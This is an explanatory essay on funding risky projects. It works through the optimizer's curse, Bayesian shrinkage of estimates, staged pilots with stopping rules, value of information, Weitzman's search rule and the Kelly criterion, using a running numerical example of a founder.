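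The Institute may have helped draw researchers' and donors' attention to the subject, which could be worth far more than its budget even if its technical work failed. A funder in 2012 had to judge its effect on attention and its technical work separately. Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about the cause but doubted the Institute could put their money in a fund reserved for such risks, and wait for an organisation they trusted more.

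## Estimating the expected value of a long shot

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky explained why the organisation would support work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that philanthropy was a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes do much of the total good and make up for many failures. Funding many projects on that expectation is called hits-based giving.

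### The case for hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still uses an illustration from that essay. It would be equally happy with a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. Karnofsky said he had no basic preference for either kind, but he expected the best opportunities to be risky for other reasons.

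One reason was the precedent of the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for farming research that led to the Green Revolution, commonly credited with saving about a billion lives. Coefficient Giving has since added the example of the March of Dimes, a nonprofit that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine although many scientists were sceptical. A funder with one such success and a long list of failures would still have done a great deal of good per dollar. Karnofsky also argued that philanthropists are well placed to take risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience, and he pointed out that venture capitalists already rely on a few big successes.

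Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that this history may leave out many failed projects. He thought this problem was limited because each funder would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. But a prominent philanthropist may make hundreds of grants, so even a short list of funders could have many failures that the history omits. His other two reasons help explain why good long shots might go unfunded, but they don't help distinguish good long shots from bad ones.

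Karnofsky also warned that funders who back exciting ideas without understanding them well will tend to choose projects "that others have chosen not to support for good reasons".

Coefficient Giving is now more cautious about its estimates than Karnofsky was in his essay. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and says that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. It therefore accepts that uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant, even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. In its illustration, the two grants are equally good only if the estimates for the risky one are right. If the risky grant really has an 8% chance of success, and success would prevent 4,000 deaths, it would prevent 320 on average, well below the 500 from the safe grant.

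### Why the best-looking option is usually overestimated

In the running example, based on the refusal alone, the founder's chance of success is about 14%, or about 5% if the organisation is a very good judge. The project then has an expected value of 571 or 211 units, compared with 200 for the conventional use. But both figures assume that a success would produce 4,000 units, which nobody has checked yet.

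The founder probably considered several ideas and chose the one that looked best. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average. An option can rank first because it is the best or because its estimate is too high, and often both are true. The option that looks best therefore tends to have been overestimated, and this tendency is called the optimizer's curse.

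Suppose someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth nothing, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. The effect is weaker when the options differ in value, because the best one more often gets the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* overstated how quickly the effect fades, because its simulation was faulty. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate still exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average. The gap falls to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

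Having more options makes the problem worse. With ten equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the estimation error on average, and with a hundred by about 2.5. If a founder had ten ideas that would each produce 1,000 units, and the errors had a standard deviation of 1,000, the best-looking idea would seem to be worth about 2,500. The founder's original 20% may be too high for the same reason, which is another argument for starting from the success rate of comparable projects.

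### A hundredfold error near the top of a list

In 2006 a major report on global health, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 for each year of healthy life saved. Only one other programme in the report looked more cost-effective. *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how GiveWell's staff spent months tracking down the spreadsheet behind the $3.41 figure and found five errors in it. Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43, almost a hundred times as much.

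Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from preventing one symptom of infection with one kind of worm, a lasting impairment of children's mental development. The spreadsheet implied that 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had this symptom, but the correct figure was about 0.23%. It also treated the symptom as only slightly less disabling than blindness, because someone had swapped two numbers in a published table. The figures implied that Latin American children lost 11.2 million years of healthy life to this worm each year, while the official total for the whole world was 915,000.

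An error of the same size in the other direction would have put deworming near the bottom of the list, where few people would have noticed it. The top of a list can therefore contain too many overestimates even if errors are equally likely in both directions. GiveWell hadn't examined any of the report's other estimates as closely, so this case can't show how common such large errors are.

GiveWell also thought the corrected calculation understated deworming's cost-effectiveness. Its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per year of healthy life, and it still considered deworming highly promising. A founder who finds that an estimate of a project's value is much too high should lower it, but the project may still be a good one.

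The founder in the running example can make similar checks, because most of the 4,000 units may depend on one assumption, such as how many families will use the service or how long the benefits will last. If the estimate assumes that the project will reach 50,000 families in a district with only 30,000, refining the other figures will not correct that error.

### Adjusting the estimate

Even after checking for mistakes, the founder should expect an unusually high estimate to be somewhat too high. Karnofsky made the general argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), which criticised people who multiply several rough guesses together and act on the result because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. He wrote that someone who reasoned this way might let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit, because of a wild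 guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives.

He also compared a restaurant with three five-star reviews to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly prefer the second. A beer-rating site he described deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

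A new project has no reviews to count, but the founder can make the same kind of adjustment, known as shrinkage, with this formula:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + weight × (original estimate − prior mean)

weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

The prior is what someone would believe about the project before seeing its own estimate. Its mean is the average result of comparable projects, and its variance measures how much their results differ. The error variance measures how far estimates like this one tend to be from the truth. If an estimate is careful and results in the field differ widely, its weight is close to 1 and the adjustment hardly changes it. The weight is close to 0 for a rough guess in a field where most projects achieve similar results, and the founder should mostly ignore such a guess.

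Suppose that comparable projects produced 1,000 units on average when they succeeded, and that the error variance is twice the prior variance. The weight is then one third, and the adjusted value of a success is

1,000 + ⅓ × (4,000 − 1,000) = 2,000 units.

The 1,000 has to be an average for successful projects only. If it included failures, the founder would count the risk of failure twice, since the chance of success already accounts for it. The 200 units from the conventional use need almost no adjustment, because people have measured that option well.

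The project is now worth 286 units with a 14.3% chance of success, and 105 with a 5.3% chance. Before the adjustment, the founder should have gone ahead in either case. Now the decision depends on how well the organisation judges projects, because after a refusal from a very good judge, the project is worth about half as much as the conventional use.

The adjustment also raises the break-even chance of success from 5% to 10%. A founder who settled on 8.6% after asking about the organisation's 4% estimate should therefore reconsider, because 8.6% is now below break-even and the project's expected value falls from 343 units to 171.

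The result depends on how accurate the original estimate was.

| Error variance compared with prior variance | Adjusted value of a success | Expected value at 14.3% | Expected value at 5.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3,400 units | 486 units | 179 units |
| Equal | 2,500 units | 357 units | 132 units |
| Twice | 2,000 units | 286 units | 105 units |
| Five times | 1,500 units | 214 units | 79 units |

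If the chance of success is 14.3%, the project beats the conventional use even if the estimate of its value is very rough. If the chance is 5.3%, a success would have to be worth 3,800 units for the project to do so, which is almost the founder's full estimate. That requires an error variance of no more than about a fourteenth of the prior variance, and the founder of a new kind of project is unlikely to have an estimate that accurate.

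Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of adjustment and called it "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is right, the adjustment removes the optimizer's curse, because the adjusted figure is the average true value of all projects with similar estimates, so it doesn't matter that the founder picked this project for its high estimate. Karnofsky warned against simply multiplying an estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe. The right reduction depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it is from the prior, and it may be much larger than a discount that feels cautious.

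A second estimate helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose another team, working from different data, also estimates with equal accuracy that a success would produce 4,000 units. Averaging the two estimates halves the error variance, which raises the adjusted value from 2,000 to 2,500 units. With an 8.6% chance of success, the project would be worth 214 units, and the founder would again have a reason to go ahead.

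### Choosing a prior

Nobody has a list of comparable projects whose successes averaged 1,000 units. A former GiveWell analyst made this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. The adjustment may work very well, the analyst wrote, for an organisation with many records of both its estimates and the measured results. But most charities have never measured their impact rigorously, and many unusual causes have no past cases to measure.

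Karnofsky had accepted much of this. He said he couldn't usefully write down a prior for charities and preferred to rely on intuition and say so openly. The analyst replied that this was ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it a Bayesian adjustment suggested a mathematical method that nobody really had.

The analyst is right that the founder shouldn't put much trust in the exact figure of 2,000. But the founder can try several priors and see whether the decision changes. With the same weight of one third, a prior mean of 500 gives an adjusted value of 1,667 units, and a prior mean of 2,000 gives 2,667. With a 14.3% chance of success, the project beats the conventional use under both priors, and with a 5.3% chance it loses under both, so the founder doesn't need a precise prior in either case. At 8.6%, however, the project is worth 143 units under the lower prior and 229 under the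 higher one. The decision then depends on the prior, and the founder needs better evidence.

### When very high estimates deserve more trust

People who favour long shots can reasonably object that the shrinkage formula assumes a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme results are very rare. If the value of successful projects followed a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1,000 units, only about one in 800 billion would be worth 8,000 or more. Yet some philanthropic successes seem to have been hundreds of times larger than the typical one. If extreme results are much more common than in a normal distribution, the distribution of results has heavy tails, and the standard formula shrinks the highest estimates too much.

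Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, use 18 baseball players from the 1970 season to show how the standard method can underestimate exceptional cases. Roberto Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 attempts, while the average for the group was 26.5%. The method moves every player's estimate the same proportion of the way towards the average, however exceptional the player is. It improved the predictions for the group as a whole, but it predicted that Clemente would manage only 29% for the rest of the season, and he managed 34.6%.

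With one heavy-tailed prior, the prediction for Clemente rose to 31.4%, which was closer but still too low. The prior also improved the prediction for Frank Robinson, who had the second-best start, but made the predictions slightly worse for the two players with the next-best starts, who had mostly been lucky. So a heavy-tailed prior raises the estimates for exceptional cases, but also for some that only look exceptional.

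Technology companies have the same problem when they test thousands of small changes to a website. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes evidence of heavy tails at the search engine Bing, Facebook and eBay. At Bing, a few outstanding ideas accounted for a large share of the gains. With a heavy-tailed prior, the company should treat most small improvements as luck but take the largest ones almost at face value.

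A founder can't simply copy this advice. A typical test at Bing involved about 20 million randomly assigned users, so engineers knew roughly how large the errors were, and a very large result was unlikely to be an accident. A founder's estimate of 4,000 units may contain a mistake like the ones in the deworming spreadsheet. If large errors are common too, an extraordinary estimate may be more likely to come from a mistake than from an extraordinary project.

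Suppose that out of 100 comparable successes, 80 are worth 250 units and 20 are worth 4,000. The average is still 1,000. Before the projects started, their founders estimated the value of a success at about 4,000 for 10 of the 20 large ones and, by mistake, for 4 of the 80 small ones. On average, a success with that estimate is really worth

(10 × 4,000 + 4 × 250) ÷ 14 = 2,929 units,

which is well above the 2,000 from the standard formula. But if founders made the mistake with 20 of the small ones, the average would be only 1,500 units.

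With a 14.3% chance of success, the project would be worth 418 units if large mistakes in such estimates are rare and 214 if they are common, so the founder should go ahead in both cases. With a 5.3% chance, it would be worth 154 or 79 units, and the founder should give up in both cases. Heavy tails matter most for a founder between these two. At 8.6%, the project would be worth 251 or 129 units, so the founder should go ahead only if large mistakes are rare. A founder who appeals to heavy tails should therefore also be able to explain why the estimate is unlikely to be badly wrong.

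### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

People disagree about whether to follow expected value when the chance of success is extremely small and the payoff extremely large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story in which a mugger offers Pascal an astronomical reward for his wallet. Jeffrey Sanford Russell continued the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life, and Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The expected value is 100 happy days, and Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. Whatever chance Pascal names, the mugger can promise enough to make the offer look worthwhile.

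Karnofsky thought shrinkage solved this problem. He took a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and supposed that someone claims an action is worth X but that the claim's error also has a standard deviation of X. The formula then gives

adjusted value = X ÷ (X² + 1).

A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so promising more makes the offer less attractive. This result depends on the normal prior and on the error growing as fast as the claim. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, but replied in the comments that neither a normal distribution nor a similar one with a longer tail was right for the mugger's offer.

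Russell considered errors in the probability instead. In his simplest model, half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half have a one in 10²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell which kind he has met. When Pascal guesses the higher figure, he should roughly halve it. That discount makes him refuse an offer that seems 50% better than keeping his wallet, but not one that seems a hundred times better. Larger errors may require a larger discount, but a big enough promise can still overcome it. Some philosophers, such as Bradley Monton, conclude that people shouldn't always maximise expected value. Others, such as Hayden Wilkinson, have defended accepting bets like these.

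A founder with a 5% or 14% chance of success doesn't have to settle that dispute, because organisations can observe how often projects with such chances succeed, and a funder could back enough of them to expect some successes. But suppose the founder claimed a one in 100,000 chance of producing 100 million units. The expected value would be 1,000 units, five times that of the conventional use. If the chance were really one in a million, the expected value would be 100 units, half that of the conventional use, and a funder probably couldn't tell from past projects which chance was right.

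The analyst in Coverage Critic described trying to estimate the chance that a speculative technology would arrive within a lifetime. The analyst's first guess was one in 10,000, the second was one in 100, and the compromise was one in 1,000. If a project looks good at one of those figures and bad at another, its expected value is too uncertain to justify spending $1 million.

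## Testing a risky idea in stages

After a very good judge rejects it, the founder's project has a 5.26% chance of producing 2,000 units. Its expected value is about 105 units, so committing the whole $1 million now would produce, on average, about 95 fewer units than the conventional use. A pilot can make the project worth starting even if both estimates stay the same.

### Why a wide spread helps someone who can stop

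Imagine a second project that also costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of producing 210 units. Its results vary far less, but its expected value is also 105 units, so committing to it at once loses the same 95 units on average.

Now suppose the founder can take $100,000 out of the $1 million for a pilot that shows for certain whether a project would work. The conventional use turns $100,000 into 20 units, so the pilot costs 20 units, and the remaining $900,000 could still produce 180. The founder finishes a project only if its pilot succeeds. Compared with the conventional use of the whole sum, the results are

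long shot: 0.0526 × (2,000 − 180) − 20 = a gain of 76 units

second project: 0.5 × (210 − 180) − 20 = a loss of 5 units.

Good news is worth 1,820 units for the long shot but only 30 for the second project, and the founder loses 20 units after bad news about either one. The long shot's wide range of possible outcomes therefore becomes an advantage once the founder can stop after bad news.

Oil companies use the same reasoning when they pay for a seismic test at a site where they expect a well to lose money. They build the rig only if the test is encouraging. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, used this example and worked out when such a project is worth starting. In their model, the estimated benefit follows a bell curve whose spread shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, and the funder can stop at any moment. Even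 a project with an expected benefit of zero is worth starting if the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing. They chose these assumptions partly to get a neat formula, so the 1.25 is only a rough guide.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the model to American proposals for making liquid fuel from coal. Estimates of the fuel's cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel, and people were arguing about whether to launch a crash programme to build a large industry. Weitzman and his colleagues thought the government should ask only whether the fuel looked good enough to justify "taking a further look". Under their main assumptions, a $10 billion subsidy programme was worth starting even if the fuel seemed likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. It was worth starting because the government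 could stop if early results were poor, even though the money spent by then might look wasted.

They also suspected that three or four chances to stop are nearly as good as continuous review, so a founder doesn't need an elaborate plan.

### What an imperfect pilot is worth

Real pilots make mistakes. Suppose 80% of projects that would work pass the pilot, and so do 20% of those that would fail. The chance of a pass is

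0.8 × 0.0526 + 0.2 × 0.9474 = 0.0421 + 0.1895 = 23.2%,

and the result, compared with the conventional use, is

0.0421 × 2,000 − 0.232 × 180 − 20 = a gain of about 22 units.

If the pilot passes, the project's chance of success is 0.0421 ÷ 0.232, or about 18%. Finishing it is worth about 364 units, twice what the remaining money would otherwise produce. A founder who had to finish the project whatever the pilot showed would still lose 95 units. Being able to stop after a failed pilot improves that result by about 117 units, which is the option value.

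If half of the projects that would fail pass the pilot, the chance of a pass rises to 51.6%, and the result is

0.0421 × 2,000 − 0.516 × 180 − 20 = a loss of about 29 units.

In this case, a pass raises the chance of success to only about 8%, which makes finishing the project worth 163 units. The founder should stop even after a pass, so running the pilot is pointless. With the other figures unchanged, the pilot is worth its cost only if fewer than about a third of bad projects pass it.

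It would be worth paying up to about $500,000, half the budget, for a perfect pilot, and up to about $250,000 for the one that 20% of bad projects pass.

*Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives a commercial example. A company needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so an investor who pays for everything at once expects to lose $1 million. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of good news, which would raise the company's chance of success to 10%. Any other result would show that the company will fail. After good news, the investment has an expected value of $100 million − $11 million = $89 million. Since the chance of good news is 10%, the experiment is worth up to $8.9 million, even though it adds to the project's total cost.

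Tests like this matter more if investors can't tell much from a first look. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a large, successful venture capital firm whose partners scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the companies' eventual performance was only 0.1.

A pilot is also useful when the original estimate is close to break-even. A founder who put the chance of success at 8.6% after asking about the organisation's estimate would lose 28 units on average by committing at once. Running the pilot first, which 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones pass, would instead gain about 72 units on average.

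### Which idea to test first

Founders with several ideas usually want to start with the one that has the highest expected value. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, showed that this can be a mistake when they can test the ideas one after another and will use only the best. His rule gives each option a reservation value, z, which solves

cost of inspecting the option = expected excess of its payoff over z.

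Each option has a value z, such that someone with a guaranteed alternative worth z would be indifferent between taking that alternative and inspecting the option. The rule is to inspect the option with the highest z first, and to stop once the best payoff found so far is higher than the z of every uninspected option.

Suppose it costs 1 to inspect either of two options. One will certainly turn out to be worth 10. The other has a 10% chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worth nothing. Their reservation values are

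sure option: 1 = 10 − z, so z = 9

long shot: 1 = 0.1 × (50 − z), so z = 40.

It is better to try the long shot first, although its expected payoff is only 5. This gives an average of 12.1 after costs, compared with 12.0 for starting with the sure option. The gain is small because the order matters only if the long shot succeeds, which saves the cost of inspecting the sure option. The long shot's 90% chance of producing nothing does little harm because the sure option is still available.

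In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two processes for making the same product. The first costs 15, takes one year, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The second costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% a year, the first process is worth 55.5 on its own and the second 19.7. Yet starting with the second gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first.

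The founder's perfect pilot has a z of about 1,620 units, so the founder should run it before settling for any use of the remaining $900,000 that would produce fewer units.

One of the rule's assumptions is that the other options will remain available. If the sure option disappears while the founder is inspecting the long shot, starting with the long shot is worth only 4, compared with 9 for taking the sure option. The figures are the same if the founder can make only one inspection. So before testing an unusual idea, the founder should check how long any conventional offer will stay open.

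The case for inspecting the long shot first also assumes that inspection does no harm. Weitzman noted that his formula can allow for a chance that inspecting an option causes a disaster that wipes out every payoff. A 25% chance of such a disaster from inspecting the long shot would lower its z from 40 to about 8.5, and the sure option would come first. A trial of a new drug or a politically explosive campaign may carry this kind of risk.

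Later work has changed some of the other assumptions. Doval (2018), in *Whether or Not to Open Pandora's Box*, allows people to take an option without inspecting it, and finds that this can change both the order of inspection and the point at which to stop. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that Weitzman's rule doesn't cover cases in which the payoff depends on everything found, as it does for a funder who can back five successful projects at once.

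Weitzman's basic model also assumes that each inspection reveals everything about one option and nothing about the others. *Nested Search* (Zhang, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. For example, a drug company might begin with an early study relevant to several possible drugs, then run a separate trial of each. Zhang shows that a similar rule still works if the possible steps form a known tree, with related options sharing their early branches. Under this rule, the company calculates a value for each available next step, takes the step with the highest value, and goes back to another branch if the results disappoint. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes that there is generally no such simple rule when options are related in less orderly ways. In those cases, Weitzman thought it better, other things being equal, to start with an option that also reveals something about the others.

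### When the lesson can be used again

A test is worth more if many later decisions depend on it. The philosopher Amanda Askell made this argument about charity in a talk, *The Moral Value of Information* (2017). One of her examples is a new drug that costs $100 per patient and is equally likely to add two years of life or ten. That averages six years, compared with five for a well-tested drug at the same price. A $5,000 trial would show whether the new drug adds two years or ten. If it adds two, doctors can switch to the older drug and gain three years per patient. There is a 50% chance of that, so the trial adds an average of 1.5 years for each future patient.

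The same $5,000 would treat 50 people with the new drug and add 300 years of life. The trial is therefore the better use of the money if it will guide treatment for more than 200 patients. Askell put the threshold at 2,000, but her figures give 200.

Askell concluded that when two options have the same expected value, people should usually invest in the less proven one, because they will learn more from it. This is compatible with Karnofsky's advice to be sceptical of rough estimates. A founder can first shrink the estimate, as Karnofsky recommended, and then add the value of what a trial would teach. Askell thought an option was most worth exploring when its value is very uncertain, people can use the answer repeatedly, and getting the answer takes few resources and causes no harmful delay.

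The founder in the running example may also be able to use a success again. Suppose that if the full project works, the founder can repeat it in one more region, where another $1 million would also produce 2,000 units instead of 200. That possibility adds

0.0526 × (2,000 − 200) = 95 units,

which cancels the loss from committing $1 million at once. With two more regions, the founder should go ahead even without a pilot.

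Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a general formula for a choice between a safe option and a risky one whose quality becomes clear after one try. Let p be the chance that the risky option is good, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight of each later choice compared with the one before it. The risky option is worth trying if the safe payoff, as a share of the payoff from a good risky option, is below

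p ÷ (1 − γ + γp).

If there are no later choices, γ is 0, and the founder should try the project only if the safe option produces less than 105 units. The threshold rises to 200 units when γ is 0.5 and to 714 when it is 0.9, even though the chance of success stays at 5.26%.

An early test may also inform other people's later choices. Weitzman and his colleagues argued for government subsidies because a company that built the first coal-fuel plant would pay for knowledge that the whole industry could use. A founder who publishes a pilot's results can reasonably count their value to others as a benefit of the pilot, but only if other people are likely to use the idea.

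### Choosing a test and a stopping rule

The founder should first write down what they would do after each possible result. If they would continue in every case, or stop in every case, the test isn't worth paying for. According to the EA Forum's *Value of information*, the value of information depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how much better the new decision would be.

It usually makes sense to start with the cheapest test that could change the decision. If a project will work only if families want the service, a $5,000 survey can give the founder some idea of whether they do. The survey is crude, since 60% of projects that would fail pass it, along with 90% of those that would work. Even so, running the $100,000 pilot only after a good survey result raises the expected gain from about 22 units to about 35, provided the survey and the pilot make independent errors, because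 the survey costs only one unit and often saves the cost of the pilot.

A cheap test is useful only if it addresses the main uncertainty. If the founder already knows that families want the service but doubts that it improves their health, signing up another thousand families will not show whether it does. If the organisation that refused the project has said what result would change its mind, the founder can test for that.

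The founder should then set the stopping rule before seeing any results. For example, the founder and the funder might agree to stop if fewer than 300 of the first 1,000 families are still using the service after twelve months. They should also agree on how to count those families and what happens to the remaining $900,000. A stricter target lets fewer bad projects through but also stops more good ones, so the founder should estimate both error rates before choosing the target.

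The rule needs a date, because otherwise a founder can always ask for a few more months. It should also cover unclear results. The founder could allow one extension with a fixed budget and count that budget as part of the pilot's cost.

### What can defeat staging

Some benefits arrive long after any reasonable deadline. In the 1990s, an experiment in five American cities offered randomly chosen families vouchers to move out of public housing in very poor areas. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, found that children who moved to low-poverty areas with these vouchers before age 13 earned 31% more in their mid-twenties. But the researchers found no effect on children's economic outcomes when they used only data up to 2008 and didn't separate children by age. If the organisers had agreed to stop unless children's earnings rose within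 ten years, they would have ended a programme that worked.

Founders of failing projects can also say that the benefits will come later. So a founder who expects a long delay should name an earlier step that the benefits depend on, and test whether it happens. In the housing experiment, families had to move to less poor areas and stay long enough for their children to grow up there, which researchers could check within a few years. Passing such a test doesn't show that the benefits will follow, so it should raise the estimated chance of success only a little.

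Other projects work only at full size. A payment service is of little use until many shops accept it, so a small trial may fail even if a national launch would succeed. Suppose that, as a result, only 40% of good projects pass the founder's pilot, while 20% of bad ones still do. The gain of 22 units then becomes a loss of about 16. The founder may do better to test one part of the project or try it at full intensity in one town. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that a nuclear test reactor can cost up to $4 billion, but computer simulations can now rule out some designs much more cheaply.

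A project can also do well in a pilot and badly at scale. In Bangladesh, a programme called No Lean Season lent poor rural families money so that one member could travel to find work in the hungry months before the harvest. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two pilots the loans raised the share of families who sent someone away by 25 to 40 percentage points. When the programme grew to more than 150,000 loans a year, the increase was at most 12 points, and in new districts there was none. Evidence Action, which ran the programme, later closed it.

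Mitchell and colleagues think much of the decline came from how loan officers chose whom to approach. Managers judged the officers by how many migration loans they made, and the easiest people to lend to were those who would have travelled anyway. A pilot run by the founder's most committed staff can easily miss this kind of problem. The founder should test the project with the staff, targets and supervision that the full version will have, and should treat a larger rollout as another stage with its own stopping rule.

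Staging also fails when founders ignore bad results. The pilot that produces an expected gain of about 22 units produces an expected loss of about 36 if the founder carries on after half of all failed pilots. The plan becomes worse than the conventional use if the founder ignores more than about one failed pilot in five. That is a small margin, given how many of the Canadian inventors carried on after advisers told them to stop.

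Funders find it hard to stop too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention investors who protect pet projects, and others who keep failing companies going to gain a reputation as founder-friendly. A promise to tolerate failure may attract founders, but it makes long shots more expensive to back, so investors who make this promise tend to choose safer projects. A funder could instead promise to stop the project on the agreed terms and consider the founder's next idea fairly.

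It also helps if someone with no stake in the project controls the second payment. But the money has to be available if the pilot succeeds. If there is a 50% chance that the funder will have lost interest by then, the expected gain falls from about 22 units to about 1. The founder should therefore ask for a written agreement to pay the remaining $900,000 if the pilot passes and to stop if it fails.

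## How much to stake, and the risk of losing everything

If the founder's pilot passes, finishing the project costs $900,000 and has an expected value of about 364 units, twice what the money would otherwise produce. A foundation with $100 million should probably pay. A charity whose entire reserves are $900,000 should be much more reluctant, even though the chance of success is the same 18%. If the project failed, the charity would have to close and would miss every later opportunity.

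### When expected value is enough

A risk-neutral funder cares only about expected value and ignores how widely the results might vary. This is sensible for a funder who makes many small, independent bets, as long as each extra dollar does about as much good as the last. A foundation that finished 20 separate projects like the founder's would have a 98% chance of at least one success, and no single failure would affect what it could do next.

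Large bets need a higher chance of winning than small ones because returns usually diminish. Suppose that every doubling of a cause's budget does the same amount of good. A double-or-nothing bet with 1% of the budget is then worth making if the chance of winning is above 50.25%, which is close to the 50% that expected value alone would require. With half the budget at stake, the chance has to be above 63%, because losing would halve the budget and undo a full doubling, while winning would add less than 0.6 of a doubling.

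Many small bets can also add up to one large bet if they are likely to fail together. If the results of 100 projects have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, their average varies about as much as the average of nine independent projects. A funder that backs 20 charities in 20 districts could see them all fail if they all need the same minister's approval.

### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake when someone can make a favourable bet again and again. For an even-money bet, which doubles the stake or loses it, with a probability p of winning, the rule is

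share of funds to stake = 2p − 1.

The rule is to stake 20% of one's funds when p is 0.60, 2% when p is 0.51, and nothing when p is 0.50 or less.

The rule follows from the way gains and losses multiply. If f is the share staked, each win multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the proportion of wins gets close to p, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

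p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 2p − 1.

The table shows what happens to $1 after 100 bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. The middle result, which half of bettors would match or beat, comes from winning 60 times.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Middle result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.24 | $4.50 |
| 20% (the Kelly rule) | $50.50 | $7.49 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
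| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

The average result keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky bettors become rich. The median result falls as the stake rises above 20%, and someone who stakes 40% each time will typically lose money even though the bet is strongly in their favour.

The same thing happens faster when the bet is less favourable. Staking everything ten times at 51% multiplies average wealth by 1.02¹⁰, a gain of about 22%. But the bettor must win all ten bets to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or 1 in 840. A bettor who does win all ten has 1,024 times the original sum. Under the Kelly rule, the bettor would stake 2% each time. The average gain over ten bets would be only 0.4%, but even a bettor who lost all ten would lose only 18% of the original sum.

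For a long shot that returns a profit of b dollars for each dollar staked, the general rule is

share of funds to stake = p − (1 − p) ÷ b.

The founder's project pays out in units of good instead of money. But suppose a fund's future donations rise and fall in proportion to the good it does. A success would produce 2,000 units, 11.1 times the 180 from the conventional use, so b is 10.1. With an 18.2% chance of success, the rule gives

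0.182 − 0.818 ÷ 10.1 = about 10%,

so a $900,000 project would suit a fund with about $9 million.

That figure depends heavily on the estimated chance of success. If the true chance were 12%, the right stake would be about 3%. A fund that staked 10% on one such project after another would typically shrink, while one that staked 5% would still grow. If the chance really is 18%, staking 5% gives up only about a fifth of the growth rate, a small loss in return for protection against an optimistic estimate. Constantin also recommends usually betting less than the Kelly amount in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, citing a former professional bookmaker.

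### What the rule assumes

The Kelly rule assumes that the bettor knows the odds, can choose any stake, will have many more independent chances to bet and can reinvest the winnings. A funder who makes a single grant and then closes doesn't fit this description, and neither does a charity whose successes bring in no new money to reinvest.

Constantin points out that the logarithm in the rule's derivation comes from multiplying the results of repeated bets. The derivation doesn't need to assume that people value money logarithmically, meaning that every doubling is worth the same to them, although people often say the rule is only for those who do. Someone who wants to end up with as much money as possible in all but extremely unlikely cases should follow the rule too.

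But the rule doesn't maximise average wealth, as the table shows. Constantin argues that people who stake everything are counting on outcomes that have zero probability in the long run. One of Constantin's readers replied that an outcome with zero probability can't raise the average. After any finite number of bets, the lucky outcome still has a small chance, such as 1 in 840, and the whole average comes from it. So someone who cared only about the average could stake everything without making a mathematical mistake, but they would have to accept that they will almost certainly end up with nothing.

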